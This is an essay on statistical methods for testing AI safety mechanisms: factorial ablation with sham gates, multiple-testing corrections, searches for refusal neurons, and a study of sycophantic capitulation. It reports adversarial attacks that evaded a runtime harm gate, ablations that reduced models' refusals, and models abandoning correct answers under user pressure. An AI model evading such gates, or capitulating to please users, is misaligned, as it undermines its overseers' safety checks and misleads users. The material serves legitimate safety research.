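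Three modules can be added in six orders, and the researchers tried one. They ran four of the eight possible combinations, so four more runs would have completed the factorial design. They could then have calculated each module's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the module's gain over all six orders. Leave-one-out results alone would have required only two more runs.

### A factorial test with a sham

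*Factorial Ablation for Causal Isolation of Runtime Alignment Mechanisms in Autonomous AI* uses a full factorial design to test a gate that screens an AI system's behaviour while the system runs. Matija Ludvig self-published the preprint on Zenodo, which does not require peer review. The design crossed three types of gate with two generators of tempting requests and two states of a ledger, for 12 combinations. Adding a sham gate as a fourth type brought the number to 16, and the study ran 11,700 trials in all.

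The term "sham" comes from sham surgery, in which patients receive the anaesthetic and the incision but not the part of the operation that should help them. A sham gate sits where the real one would but makes no informed judgement about harm. It controls for the effects of having a gate at all, such as an extra processing step or a change in the format of the input. Matched random ablation instead controls for the damage done by taking something out.

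A sham gate that lets every request through controls for the extra machinery, while one that blocks requests at random, as often as the real gate does, also controls for blocking. Suppose a system complies with 60% of harmful requests without a gate and 3% with the real gate, which blocks 30% of all requests. If a sham that blocks 30% of requests at random reduces compliance to 42%, then 18 of the 57 percentage points come from blocking requests indiscriminately and 39 from selecting which requests to block.

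The Safe Transformer includes a condition close to a sham of the first kind, in which a bit is fixed at "safe". This leaves the module in place but gives the upper layers no information about the request. In that condition the model refused about as often as the original, so the added module hardly affected refusal, though it did affect performance in mathematics.

### What an effect size of 0.924 means

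Ludvig reports that the type of gate was the dominant factor, with a partial eta squared of 0.924. This statistic is

η²p = SS_gate / (SS_gate + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. SS_gate is the variation between the averages for each type of gate, and SS_error is the variation among trials run under the same conditions. A value of 0.924 means that the type of gate accounts for 92.4% of the variation that remains after setting aside the other factors and the interactions, not that the gate stops 92.4% of harmful actions.

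Readers need the raw rates as well as η²p, because a trivial difference can produce as high a value as a large one if the results are consistent enough. If a system resists in 96% of one group of trials and in none of a second, equally large group, η²p is about 0.92. If two gates differ by one point on a 100-point scale, and repeated trials with the same gate have a standard deviation of 0.14 points, η²p is about 0.93.

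Ablation tests of such modules can also be circular. If the test measures whether a harmful action goes through, and the gate controls what goes through, a large effect mostly confirms that the code works as designed. The catch rate on new requests is more informative. The gate flagged 99.4% of 720 benchmark items it had not seen before. It also caught 88.4% of paraphrases without any trigger words, while a keyword filter caught none, so the gate does more than match vocabulary.

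Deliberate attacks were much more successful. An automated search for adversarial text evaded the gate 94% of the time, human testers 51.3%, and a language model that adapted its wording 46%. Removing a gate can change the outcome only for requests it would have caught, so its necessity would be at most 6 points against the automated attack, versus up to 99.4 on the benchmarks. Another version of the abstract, based on 9,100 trials and without the sham, says that the protocol can establish whether a mechanism is "necessary and sufficient" for resistance. Because evasion rates differ so much between kinds of request, any such conclusion has to specify which requests it covers.

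### Repeating a trial is not new evidence

The study's p-value, below 10⁻¹⁰, also needs caution, because a gate of this kind is nearly deterministic: it usually makes the same decision whenever it receives the same text. Suppose a researcher runs 100 requests 100 times each. The 10,000 trials contain little more information about the gate than the first 100 did. A common approximation for the effective number of independent trials is

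n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the total number of trials, m is the number of trials per request, and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same request. If the repeats always agree, ρ is 1 and n_eff is 100. If ρ is 0.9, n_eff is only 111. Repeats barely change η²p, but they shrink the p-value if the analysis treats every trial as independent. Paraphrases of one request are also correlated, though less than exact repeats.

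Some of Sohail and Haider's safety layers are ordinary code, such as a rule that hides the delete button from users who may not delete. They argue that a 100% success rate for such a rule is a structural fact rather than a statistical estimate, so a few trials are enough to check that the code works. They are right about fixed rules, but a gate with a learned classifier is different because nobody can tell from its code which wordings it will catch. Repeating the same requests won't reveal this either, so researchers need to test new ones, and they should count distinct requests rather than trials.

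### The metric can decide the verdict

*Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) studies looped language models, which pass the text through the same layers several times and let users take the answer after any loop. A model may refuse a request after two loops and comply after four. The paper's training method, SafeBridge, is meant to make the answer safe after every loop. It combines several parts, some in the network and some in the training objective.

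Researchers removed one module at a time and tested each resulting version on the same set of harmful requests, using three attack methods. With each method, they built attacks against each of four loops and tried them on all four, which makes 48 settings.

| Version | Mean attack success rate | Highest rate in any setting |
|---|---|---|
| Full SafeBridge | 4.40% | 24% |
| Without adjustments specific to each loop | 15.35% | 59% |
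| Without the link from an early loop to later ones | 7.69% | 31% |
| Without the penalty for unsafe answers | 20.83% | 47% |
| Without extra weight on the weakest loop | 6.75% | 29% |
| Without equal weight on every trained loop | 9.13% | 27% |
| Without the consistency term | 5.19% | 33% |

The consistency term penalises training updates that make an answer's safety score fall from one loop to the next. Leaving it out raised the mean by 0.79 points, less than leaving out any other part did. But it raised the highest rate by 9 points, more than leaving out three of the other five parts did. It also increased the share of cases in which a safe answer became harmful at the next loop, from 1.83% to 3.29%. Equal weighting had the third-largest effect on the mean but the smallest on the highest rate.

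The maximum is arguably the better measure of security, because an attacker who can choose the setting will choose the worst one. But it is much noisier, since it depends on a single setting. If each setting has about 100 requests and the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference between 24% and 33% is roughly 6 points. The highest of 48 measured rates also tends to overstate the true maximum, because chance may have raised the rate in that setting. Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated training runs for these comparisons, so the 9-point rise suggests, but does not establish, that the consistency term protects the worst case.

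### Training around a missing module

The consistency term is used only during training, so removing it meant training another model without it. The other terms in the objective still trained that model to give safe answers, and they may have largely compensated for the missing term. A small difference between the two models therefore doesn't show that the term had little effect in the original training run.

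The same thing can happen with a physical module. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score is above 0.5. The score on harmful requests is w + v, where w comes from a safety module and v from the rest of the network. Both start at zero, and training reduces the loss

L = ½(1 − w − v)²

In this example, the model's refusal score is w + v, where w is the safety module's contribution and v is the contribution of the rest of the network. Both start at zero, and the training target is 1. Each update changes w and v in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − w − v. If the module learns four times as fast as the rest, training ends with w = 0.8 and v = 0.2. The rest of the network stops learning at that point because no error remains. Switching off the module then lowers the score to 0.2, and the model complies. But if developers train a new model without the module, v rises to 1, and the new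 model refuses. The module is therefore necessary for refusal in the first model, although a network trained without it also learns to refuse.

This compensation happens over many weight updates, unlike self-repair. It is less of a concern for the three *SafeMind* modules because they surround a finished language model that was not retrained between runs.

Retraining can also exaggerate a module's importance. Developers usually choose settings such as the learning rate and loss weights to suit the full system, and a version without the module may need different ones. A fair comparison would require tuning both versions with the same effort.

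A model can compensate for a missing module only if its training data also rewards the behaviour the module would have produced. Feng and colleagues gave their comparison model no refusals to learn from. A better test would train a model without the module on the same 18,000 unsafe prompts used to train the classifier, each paired with a refusal. If that model refused as reliably as the Safe Transformer, developers would not need the bit to get refusals, though they might still want it as a readable record of how the model classified each request.

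## What does a significance threshold decide when many components are tested?

A significance threshold limits how often a test produces a false positive, meaning a component that passes although the null hypothesis is true of it. At p = 0.05, the limit is one in twenty per test. If none of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7b-chat affected refusal and a researcher tested every head at this threshold, about 51 would pass (1,024 × 0.05).

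The problem remains when some heads do affect refusal. Suppose that 10 of the 1,024 heads do, and the test detects 8 of them. The other 1,014 still produce about 51 false positives, so roughly 86% of the heads that pass the test do not affect refusal.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 1,024 heads, p must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The chance of any false positive in the whole search is then at most 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

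The Bonferroni correction makes the search miss more real effects. If a head's true effect is three times its standard error (the amount by which the estimate typically varies by chance), a one-sided test at 0.05 detects it 91% of the time without the correction and 18% of the time with it. In the earlier coin-toss calculation, six changed answers in the same direction are enough for p < 0.05, but correcting for 1,024 heads raises the requirement to 16, so a head that controls only ten refusals in the test set could never pass.

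### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

A researcher who wants a list of promising components may accept a few false positives if they make up a small share of the list. The expected share of false positives is called the false discovery rate, and in 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple way to control it. The researcher chooses the false discovery rate they will accept, q, and sorts the p-values of the m components from smallest to largest. The cut-off for the p-value at rank i is i × q/m. The researcher finds the last rank at which the p-value is no larger than its cut-off, then selects that component and every component with a smaller p-value.

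Here is the procedure for ten components with q = 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Cut-off | At or below its cut-off? | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.120 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.350 | 0.040 | No | No |
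| 9 | 0.620 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.050 | No | No |

The last p-value within its cut-off is at rank 5, so the procedure selects the first five components, including the third, whose p-value is above its cut-off. An uncorrected threshold of 0.05 would select six components, and the Bonferroni correction would select two.

The cut-offs come from an estimate of how many false positives to expect. If none of the ten components mattered, about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have p-values of 0.024 or less by chance. Five components have p-values that low, so the estimated share of false positives among them is 0.24/5, or 4.8%, just under the 5% limit.

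The 5% is an average over many hypothetical searches, so the false share in any one list can be higher. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively correlated in certain ways. A stricter version works for any correlation by dividing every cut-off by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For ten tests the divisor is about 2.9, and only the first component in the table would remain.

### Permutation tests and the largest effect

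Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg both start from p-values, which are valid only if the assumptions behind them hold. A permutation test needs fewer assumptions because it builds the null distribution from the data. Suppose a researcher records the probability of refusal for each prompt with and without a head. If the ablation does nothing, the two numbers for a prompt are interchangeable. The researcher therefore swaps them at random for about half the prompts, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is (1 + k)/(1 + N), as for random masks, but here N is the number of shuffles and k is the number of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one.

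Researchers can combine this shuffling test with Bonferroni, but reaching a threshold of 0.05/1,024 takes at least 20,479 shuffles. The maximum-statistic correction needs far fewer. In each shuffle, the researcher makes the same swaps for all 1,024 heads and keeps only the largest difference. If 95% of these maxima are below 4 points, any head whose difference in the unshuffled data is above 4 points passes, and the chance of any false positive among the 1,024 heads is about 5%. Researchers usually divide each difference by its standard error first, so that the noisiest heads don't determine the cut-off.

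The maximum-statistic correction also accounts for correlation between heads. If all 1,024 heads had identical effects on every prompt, the largest difference would equal the difference for any single head, and the cut-off would be no stricter than for one test, whereas Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by 1,024.

None of these corrections helps if the null hypothesis is uninteresting. Ablating almost any head changes the probability of refusal slightly, so with enough prompts, a test could correctly reject "no effect" for nearly all 1,024 heads.

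### A search for safety neurons in ten models

Li and colleagues dealt with this by using ordinary neurons as the baseline, as described earlier. Their study of ten models that process text and images is one of the most careful searches for safety components.

For the text search, they collected 900 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones. They scored each neuron by how much its average activation on refused harmful requests differed from its average on answered harmless ones, relative to its own variation. They kept the neurons whose scores were more than three standard deviations from their layer's average.

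This first step ranks neurons without testing them, so the evidence comes from the second step. In a bell curve, 2,700 values in a million lie more than three standard deviations from the average. The researchers started with about a million neurons per model and kept 1,800 to 2,300, so a similar number might well have passed in a network with no safety mechanism.

In that step, they took up to 500 of the highest-ranked candidates and replaced each one's activation with its average on harmless requests. Over 250 harmful requests, they measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would start with the first token of a stock refusal phrase. They did the same for their 300 control neurons, which they had spread across layers in the same proportions as the candidates. Each candidate's score was

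Z = (D − μ) / σ

where D is the candidate's average drop, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the average drops for the controls. They converted Z to a one-sided p-value using the bell curve and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05. A neuron also had to lower the refusal probability when replaced, and the probe and the intervention had to agree on the direction of its effect.

To expose any backup neurons that self-repair had hidden, they then held all the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the whole search with new probes and controls, for three rounds in total. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons in successive rounds. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set. But some of the neurons found later may not be backups. The first round tested at most 500 of roughly 2,000 candidates, so a neuron confirmed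 in the second round may have ranked too low to be tested in the first.

For the image search, the researchers paired each of 2,417 harmful images with the same neutral question, which asked for the steps of the activity shown. They followed the same procedure but searched one more type of component.

| | Text search | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons confirmed per model | 48 to 130 | 0 to 9 |
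| Change in refusal on held-out examples from the same sources | Fell by 9 to 33 points | Fell by 2.8 to 40 points |
| Change in refusal on examples from other sources | Fell by 2 to 21 points | From a fall of 6.3 points to a rise of 3.7 |

The text neurons' effect carried over to new requests in all ten models. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because scores on a test of academic knowledge changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. However, the paper doesn't report a matched random ablation for the whole set of neurons, so it compares them with ordinary neurons only one at a time.

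The image neurons show how a component can pass a strict test and still not generalise. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one neuron lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out images but made no difference on images from other sources. One collection supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, and Li and colleagues suspect that the image neurons respond to visual patterns peculiar to the search data. A correction for multiple testing can't prevent this, because the effect on images like those in the search data is real.

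Two models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B, had no confirmed image neurons. This is not very informative for GLM, which refused only 5.7% of the harmful images, but Gemma refused more than 90%. Li and colleagues conclude that refusal of harmful images is spread too widely for single-neuron tests to find, not that it has no internal basis.

### What passing the test means

A neuron can pass the test with a tiny effect, because the null hypothesis is only that it affects refusal no more than a typical control does. Suppose replacing a control lowers the refusal probability by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0002. A candidate that lowers it by 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point, then has a Z of 4.5 and passes easily. The evidence that the neurons matter in practice comes from ablating the whole set.

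The controls may also make the test too easy to pass. The researchers chose candidates because their activations differ between harmful and harmless requests, so replacing a candidate's activation with its harmless average usually changes it considerably. The same replacement tends to change a control neuron's activation less, because its average is probably similar for both kinds of request. A harder test would match the size of the change in controls and candidates, as Kousar and Zia did with their shuffled shifts.

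The p-values also depend on the assumption that the controls' effects follow a bell curve, even far from the average. Among 500 candidates, a neuron that passes alone needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which corresponds to a Z of about 3.7. Three hundred controls are too few to show how often an ordinary neuron would score that high. Researchers could avoid the assumption by ranking each candidate among the controls, but the smallest possible p-value would then be 1/301, or about 0.003. With 500 candidates, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-offs don't reach that value until rank 34, so the procedure would select either at least 34 candidates or none. The text search might have reached that number in its first round, but the image search probably could not have, since it never confirmed more than five neurons in a round.

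If a few ordinary neurons have unusually large effects, the bell curve can badly underestimate how often ordinary neurons score above 3.7. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, exceeds 3.7 about 38 times as often. If all 500 candidates were ordinary neurons, about two would reach this score, compared with 0.05 under the bell curve. Li and colleagues report no check of this assumption. They could check it by drawing another 500 ordinary neurons and testing them as if they were candidates. The procedure should usually confirm none of them.

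Even if the assumption holds, the lists contain some false positives, about two to seven per model if the rate is 5% of 48 to 130 neurons. The researchers controlled the rate separately in each of three rounds, so for the combined list it is only guaranteed to be at most 15%, although it is probably closer to 5%. All the candidates in a round also share the same 300 controls. If those controls happen to vary less than ordinary neurons, every candidate's score rises.

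### Losing the phrase or losing the decision

The threshold applies only to the quantity the researchers tested, which here was the probability that a response opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Neurons that only make refusals start with that phrase could pass as easily as neurons that determine whether the model refuses.

Li and colleagues separated the two by dividing the drop in refusal as judged by GPT-4o by the drop measured with their list of refusal phrases. A ratio near 1 means the ablation removed refusals themselves, and a ratio near 0 means it mostly removed the usual wording. On 472 harmful text requests, the ratio ranged from 0.09 for Qwen3.5-9B to 1.88 for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Qwen3.5-9B had 100 confirmed neurons, more than most of the other models, but on these requests they mainly affected how it phrased its refusals.

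The ratio also depends on the requests. For Gemma-4-31B, it was 0.97 on the 472 requests but 0.09 on the 200 questions described earlier, where the drop measured with the phrase list was much larger than the drop measured with GPT-4o. A significant neuron may therefore control the decision for some requests and only the wording for others. Using complete answers in the search would address this, but it would take far more computation than using the probability of one token.

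### Other null hypotheses

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests, and some of them seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers who study network internals need a similar check, in which they apply their whole method to a network that can't contain the mechanism they are looking for.

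The simplest such network has the same architecture but random weights. Researchers create many of these networks, run the full analysis on each, and calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with networks in place of shuffles.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tries this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that predict whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies, because even random layers pass on information about which words a review contains. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only those on the middle layers did better than probes on the random networks. Correcting for the number of layers would not have revealed where the trained model did no better than random networks, since the probes did beat guessing.

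A random network is less useful as a control for ablating refusal, because it writes gibberish and so has no refusals to remove. It could still test the first stage of a safety search by showing how many neurons the probe flags when the network has learned nothing. For the ablation stage, the same model before safety training might be a better control, provided that it refuses some requests. The paper lists other options, including partly trained models, networks with one block of layers randomised, and shuffled labels. Each removes something different, so a component that passes against one null can fail against another.

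Whole circuits need their own null hypotheses. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) develops formal tests for circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these tests as the closest existing version of the practice it recommends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites Shi and colleagues' work as part of the evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

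The choice of null hypothesis affects how easily a circuit passes such tests. If the null is that the circuit works no better than a random one of the same size, it passes only if there is strong evidence that it does better. But if the null is that the circuit works as well as the full model, it passes whenever the data are too weak to show a difference, so a small sample makes passing easier.

### Looking at the results early

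All the thresholds so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. But a researcher might test a head on 100 harmful requests, get p = 0.08, and run another 100. Each extra look at the results is another opportunity for a false positive. If the ablation does nothing and the researcher stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five and 19% with ten. With no limit on the number of looks, it approaches 100%.

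Asiaee addresses this with anytime-valid methods, which remain correct however often researchers look and whenever they stop. The main tool is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … in which

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

Here θ is the true value, such as the ablated model's refusal rate, and δ is the permitted chance of error. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee only for a single n.

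One way to build the sequence is to divide δ among all possible sample sizes. Asiaee assigns δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²) to sample size n, which adds up to δ over all n. The interval is then the observed average plus or minus

√( ln(2/δ_n) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 requests, this gives a margin of 9.5 percentage points. The same kind of interval has a margin of 4.3 points if the results are checked only once, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the margin.

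A more efficient method treats the test as a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to reject the claim that an ablated model refuses half of all harmful requests. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and gains 25% after each refusal and loses 25% after any other answer. If the model does refuse half the time, these bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The researcher can therefore check the total after every request and reject the claim as soon as it reaches 20. If the model refuses every time, that takes 14 requests. To get an interval, the researcher runs such a game for every possible refusal rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected.

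The bets can adapt to how much the results vary, so the method needs far fewer samples when they vary little. In Asiaee's experiments with GPT-2 small, the betting method needed 102 samples to show that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's preference for the right name in the Mary-and-John task. The simpler method needed 1,875. In a separate test on an image classifier, a simulated researcher checked the results every ten samples and stopped at the first favourable one. Over 500 runs per setting, the intervals from both methods contained the true value at least as often as guaranteed. Asiaee did not test refusal, but the method requires only a score with a fixed range, such as a refusal rate.

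Researchers also tend to change which prompts they test as results come in, such as by focusing on a topic where the ablated model has started to comply. A plain average would then overstate how often the model complies. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result. If a topic makes up 10% of the target population but 40% of the tested prompts, each of its results gets a weight of one quarter. In his experiments, weighting kept the estimates accurate, but confirming a borderline result took a median of 3,800 samples with a sampler that learned from earlier failures, compared with 1,217 under ordinary random sampling.

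Researchers who search many components still have to correct for how many they test. Asiaee divides δ by the number of components, as in a Bonferroni correction. For 1,024 heads and 1,000 requests, this widens the simple method's margin from 9.5 to 11.2 points, a modest increase compared with that from repeated looks. The correction still makes small effects harder to detect, such as the 4.8-point drop that Aamir and Bin Adil measured when they removed their capitulation direction.

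### Would the same search find the same components?

Controlling false positives does not make a search repeatable. Suppose a search lists only true positives but has a 50% chance of detecting each real component. If two such searches were run independently, on average a quarter of the real components would appear on both lists and three quarters on at least one. Only about a third of the components found would be on both lists.

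This measure of overlap, the number of shared components divided by the number in either list, is called the Jaccard index. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, used it to compare circuits from repeated searches in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about one billion parameters. The circuits were for three simple language tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject.

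When they drew 100 new samples from the original prompts, with replacement, the average index was 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The index was 0.79 with newly generated datasets and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The resampled index may be lower partly because a sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts.

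Some of the instability comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often close to half its average. When effects were estimated from gradients, a common shortcut, the standard deviation often exceeded the average. Small differences in score then lead a search that keeps only the highest-scoring connections to find different circuits.

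The choice of method mattered even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some settings produced circuits with an index below 0.1 relative to the median circuit. But many of these circuits were poor. On the Mary-and-John task, every variant disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and differences among such circuits are weak evidence about circuits that work. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

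Different lists of components can also describe the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that requires copying an earlier token. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared across most of the frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

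To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation had already shown that the rules used different components in six of these models, and in those six the circuit search found circuits that differed in both structure and function. The negative result for token frequency is therefore informative, although the test could reliably detect only accuracy differences above about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points.

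A repeated search for safety neurons could therefore find a different list without contradicting the first. Li and colleagues don't report repeating their search on resampled requests, so it is unclear how many of the 48 to 130 neurons would reappear. They measured the drop in refusal for the set they ablated, and another set might produce the same drop. Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the extraction and keeping only the connections that appear in most runs. Researchers could do the same with safety neurons, then ablate the recurring ones on new requests to see how much of the drop remains.

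## Why is a result near the threshold hard to interpret?

Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests, and ablating a component makes it comply with 5 of those 90 while still refusing none of the other 10. Five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so the coin-toss calculation from earlier, called McNemar's exact test, gives p = 0.0625, which is above the 0.05 threshold. If the model had lost 6 refusals instead of 5, p would be 0.031, which is below the threshold.

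A single prompt therefore determines whether the result is significant, although drops of 5 and 6 points mean almost the same thing for safety. A single judge error can also change the result. If the ablated model loses 6 refusals but the judge mistakenly counts one of its other answers as a new refusal, the split becomes 6 to 1 and p rises to 0.125.

Pairing the answers helps. If a researcher ignored the pairing and compared 90 refusals in one group of 100 with 84 in another, the p-value would be about 0.21, because an unpaired test has to allow for the two groups containing different requests. But the result of a paired test still depends on which requests the researcher happened to use. Suppose the ablation removes the refusal on 6% of all harmful requests and never adds one. If two researchers each test it on 100 new requests, each has about a 56% chance of getting p < 0.05, so they will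 reach opposite conclusions about half the time.

### The capitulation direction

A November 2026 preprint by Aamir and Bin Adil, who are independent researchers, shows how these problems arise in real data. Their preregistered study is about capitulation, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. This is sycophancy rather than refusal, but the design would work equally well for a safety component.

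Eight Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, answered trivia questions from a pool of 568. A scripted user then objected in one of four ways, such as expressing doubt or sounding upset, and the model answered again. The researchers recorded a flip if the model switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a hold if it stayed correct. For each question that had produced both flips and holds, they subtracted the average activation on holds from the average on flips. They then averaged these differences across questions to get the capitulation direction.

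Before ablating a direction, they required it to pass a test they had fixed in advance. The main condition was an AUROC of at least 0.70. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen flip scores higher along the direction than a randomly chosen hold, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The researchers left out each question in turn, recomputed the direction from the others, and used it to score the omitted question. The direction also had to do clearly better than directions computed from shuffled labels.

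Testing a direction on questions that weren't used to find it makes a large difference. In a pilot with 52 episodes and activations of 1,536 numbers each, Aamir and Bin Adil got an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to find the direction, but 0.53 on left-out questions (*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, 2026). With so many numbers per episode, some direction will separate almost any two small groups.

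In the November study, all five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer failed the gate. Qwen-7B passed with 0.778, Qwen-14B with 0.720 and Llama-8B with 0.710. As a positive control, the researchers ran the same procedure on the direction separating prompts that contain an objection from prompts that don't, which had to exist. It scored 1.000 in every model, and they conclude that a failed gate is evidence of absence. That conclusion is too strong, because an extra sentence in the prompt is about the easiest thing to detect in a model's activations. The control shows that the procedure works, but not that it could find a faint signal.

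They then projected the direction out of three models and measured the flip rate on questions they had not used to find the direction. Qwen-1.5B, which had failed the gate, served as a negative control.

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Flip rate before ablation | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.632 | Fail | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-8B | 0.710 | Pass | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
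| Qwen-7B | 0.778 | Pass | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the interval for Qwen-7B excludes zero. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how far a direction clears the gate predicts whether removing it will change behaviour. They emphasise Qwen-1.5B, whose direction did significantly better than shuffled labels but, on their reading, had no effect when ablated.

### One significant result and one null

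That conclusion requires the models to differ from each other, which is a separate question from whether each one differs from zero. Aamir and Bin Adil don't report tests of these differences, so the figures in this table are approximations calculated from the published intervals. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard errors are roughly 1.8 points for Qwen-7B, 2.0 for Qwen-1.5B and 1.7 for Llama-8B. The standard error of a difference between two independent estimates is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and z is the difference divided by that standard error.

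| Models compared | Difference in effect | Standard error | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B and Qwen-1.5B | 2.7 points | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Qwen-7B and Llama-8B | 6.2 points | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B | 3.5 points | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.19 |

The two Qwen models could easily have the same true effect. The interval for Qwen-1.5B, the negative control, extends to a drop of 5.9 points, so it does not rule out an effect as large as the 4.8 points measured in Qwen-7B. The contrast is slightly stronger as a share of the starting flip rate. Qwen-7B's flips fell by 27%, and a 27% fall in Qwen-1.5B would be 6.5 points, just outside its interval. But Qwen-7B's true fall could be as small as 7%. Ablating other directions in Qwen-7B would be a better control, because it would show what removing any direction does to that model.

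Gelman and Stern (2006) describe this mistake in general terms in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*. Even a large gap between two p-values can come from a small difference between the effects, so the problem isn't limited to pairs like 0.049 and 0.051. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on Gelman's blog, gives the example of two identical experiments with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. The z-scores are 1.28 and 2.81, and their difference is only 1.1 times its standard error, yet most researchers would call the first result null and the second strong evidence.

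The evidence that Qwen-7B differs from Llama-8B is stronger, and would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the three comparisons (corrected p of about 0.04). But the two models come from different developers and were trained differently, so the difference may have nothing to do with the gate.

The measured effects also don't follow the order of the gate scores. The direction with the lowest AUROC reduced flips by 2.1 points, the middle one increased them by 1.4, and the highest reduced them by 4.8. These effects fit the claimed pattern only if both non-significant ones count as zero. With three models, the one with the highest AUROC would also show the largest drop one time in three by chance.

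The gate is also a threshold and has the same problem. Aamir and Bin Adil give no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. If Llama-8B's score came from about 150 flips and 150 holds, its standard error would be roughly 0.03, so the true value could well be below 0.70. Qwen-14B could have provided a fourth test of the pattern. The researchers planned to ablate its direction once it passed the gate, but they postponed the run because of a spending limit that was also in their plan. They predict that the ablation will have no effect. Finding none would be only modest support, because Qwen-14B flips less than any other model in the study, which leaves less flipping for ablation to reduce.

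### What can move a label

An effect of 4.8 points is small enough for measurement details to matter, and Aamir and Bin Adil document five that changed their results. One is numerical precision, which changed about one label in ten.

Such changes can hide an effect even if they are equally common in both directions. In the example of 6 lost refusals and none gained, a mismatch in precision between the two runs might change ten more labels, five in each direction. The estimated drop would still be 6 points, but the split would be 11 to 5 and p would rise from 0.031 to 0.21.

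The result can also depend on how researchers classify the answers. After an objection, a model may drop its correct answer without committing to a new one, which Aamir and Bin Adil call abandonment. In Qwen-1.5B, they compared objections that sounded upset with objections that expressed doubt. Only the upset version caused a flip on 15 questions, and only the doubtful version did on 37, so doubt appeared more effective (p = 0.003 before correction). When they counted abandonment as well as flips, the difference leaned towards the upset version (p = 0.079).

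The same distinction probably explains a puzzle in their results for Qwen-14B. They report almost equal overall rates for the two kinds of objection, 19.5% and 18.8%, although the paired test showed a clear difference. They take this as a case where overall rates mislead, but the two calculations cannot disagree in this way if they use the same questions and the same outcome. The paired counts were 33 and 10 out of 339 questions, so the flip rates on those questions differed by 23/339, or 6.8 percentage points. The nearly equal rates must describe something else, most likely flips and abandonment together.

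When a user claimed that the model's friends disagreed with it, some models replied that they had no friends and never returned to the question. The judge wrongly labelled these objections to the premise as abandoned answers. They made up between 50% and 99% of the answers with that label, depending on the model, and occurred mostly when the pushback didn't explicitly ask the model to reconsider.

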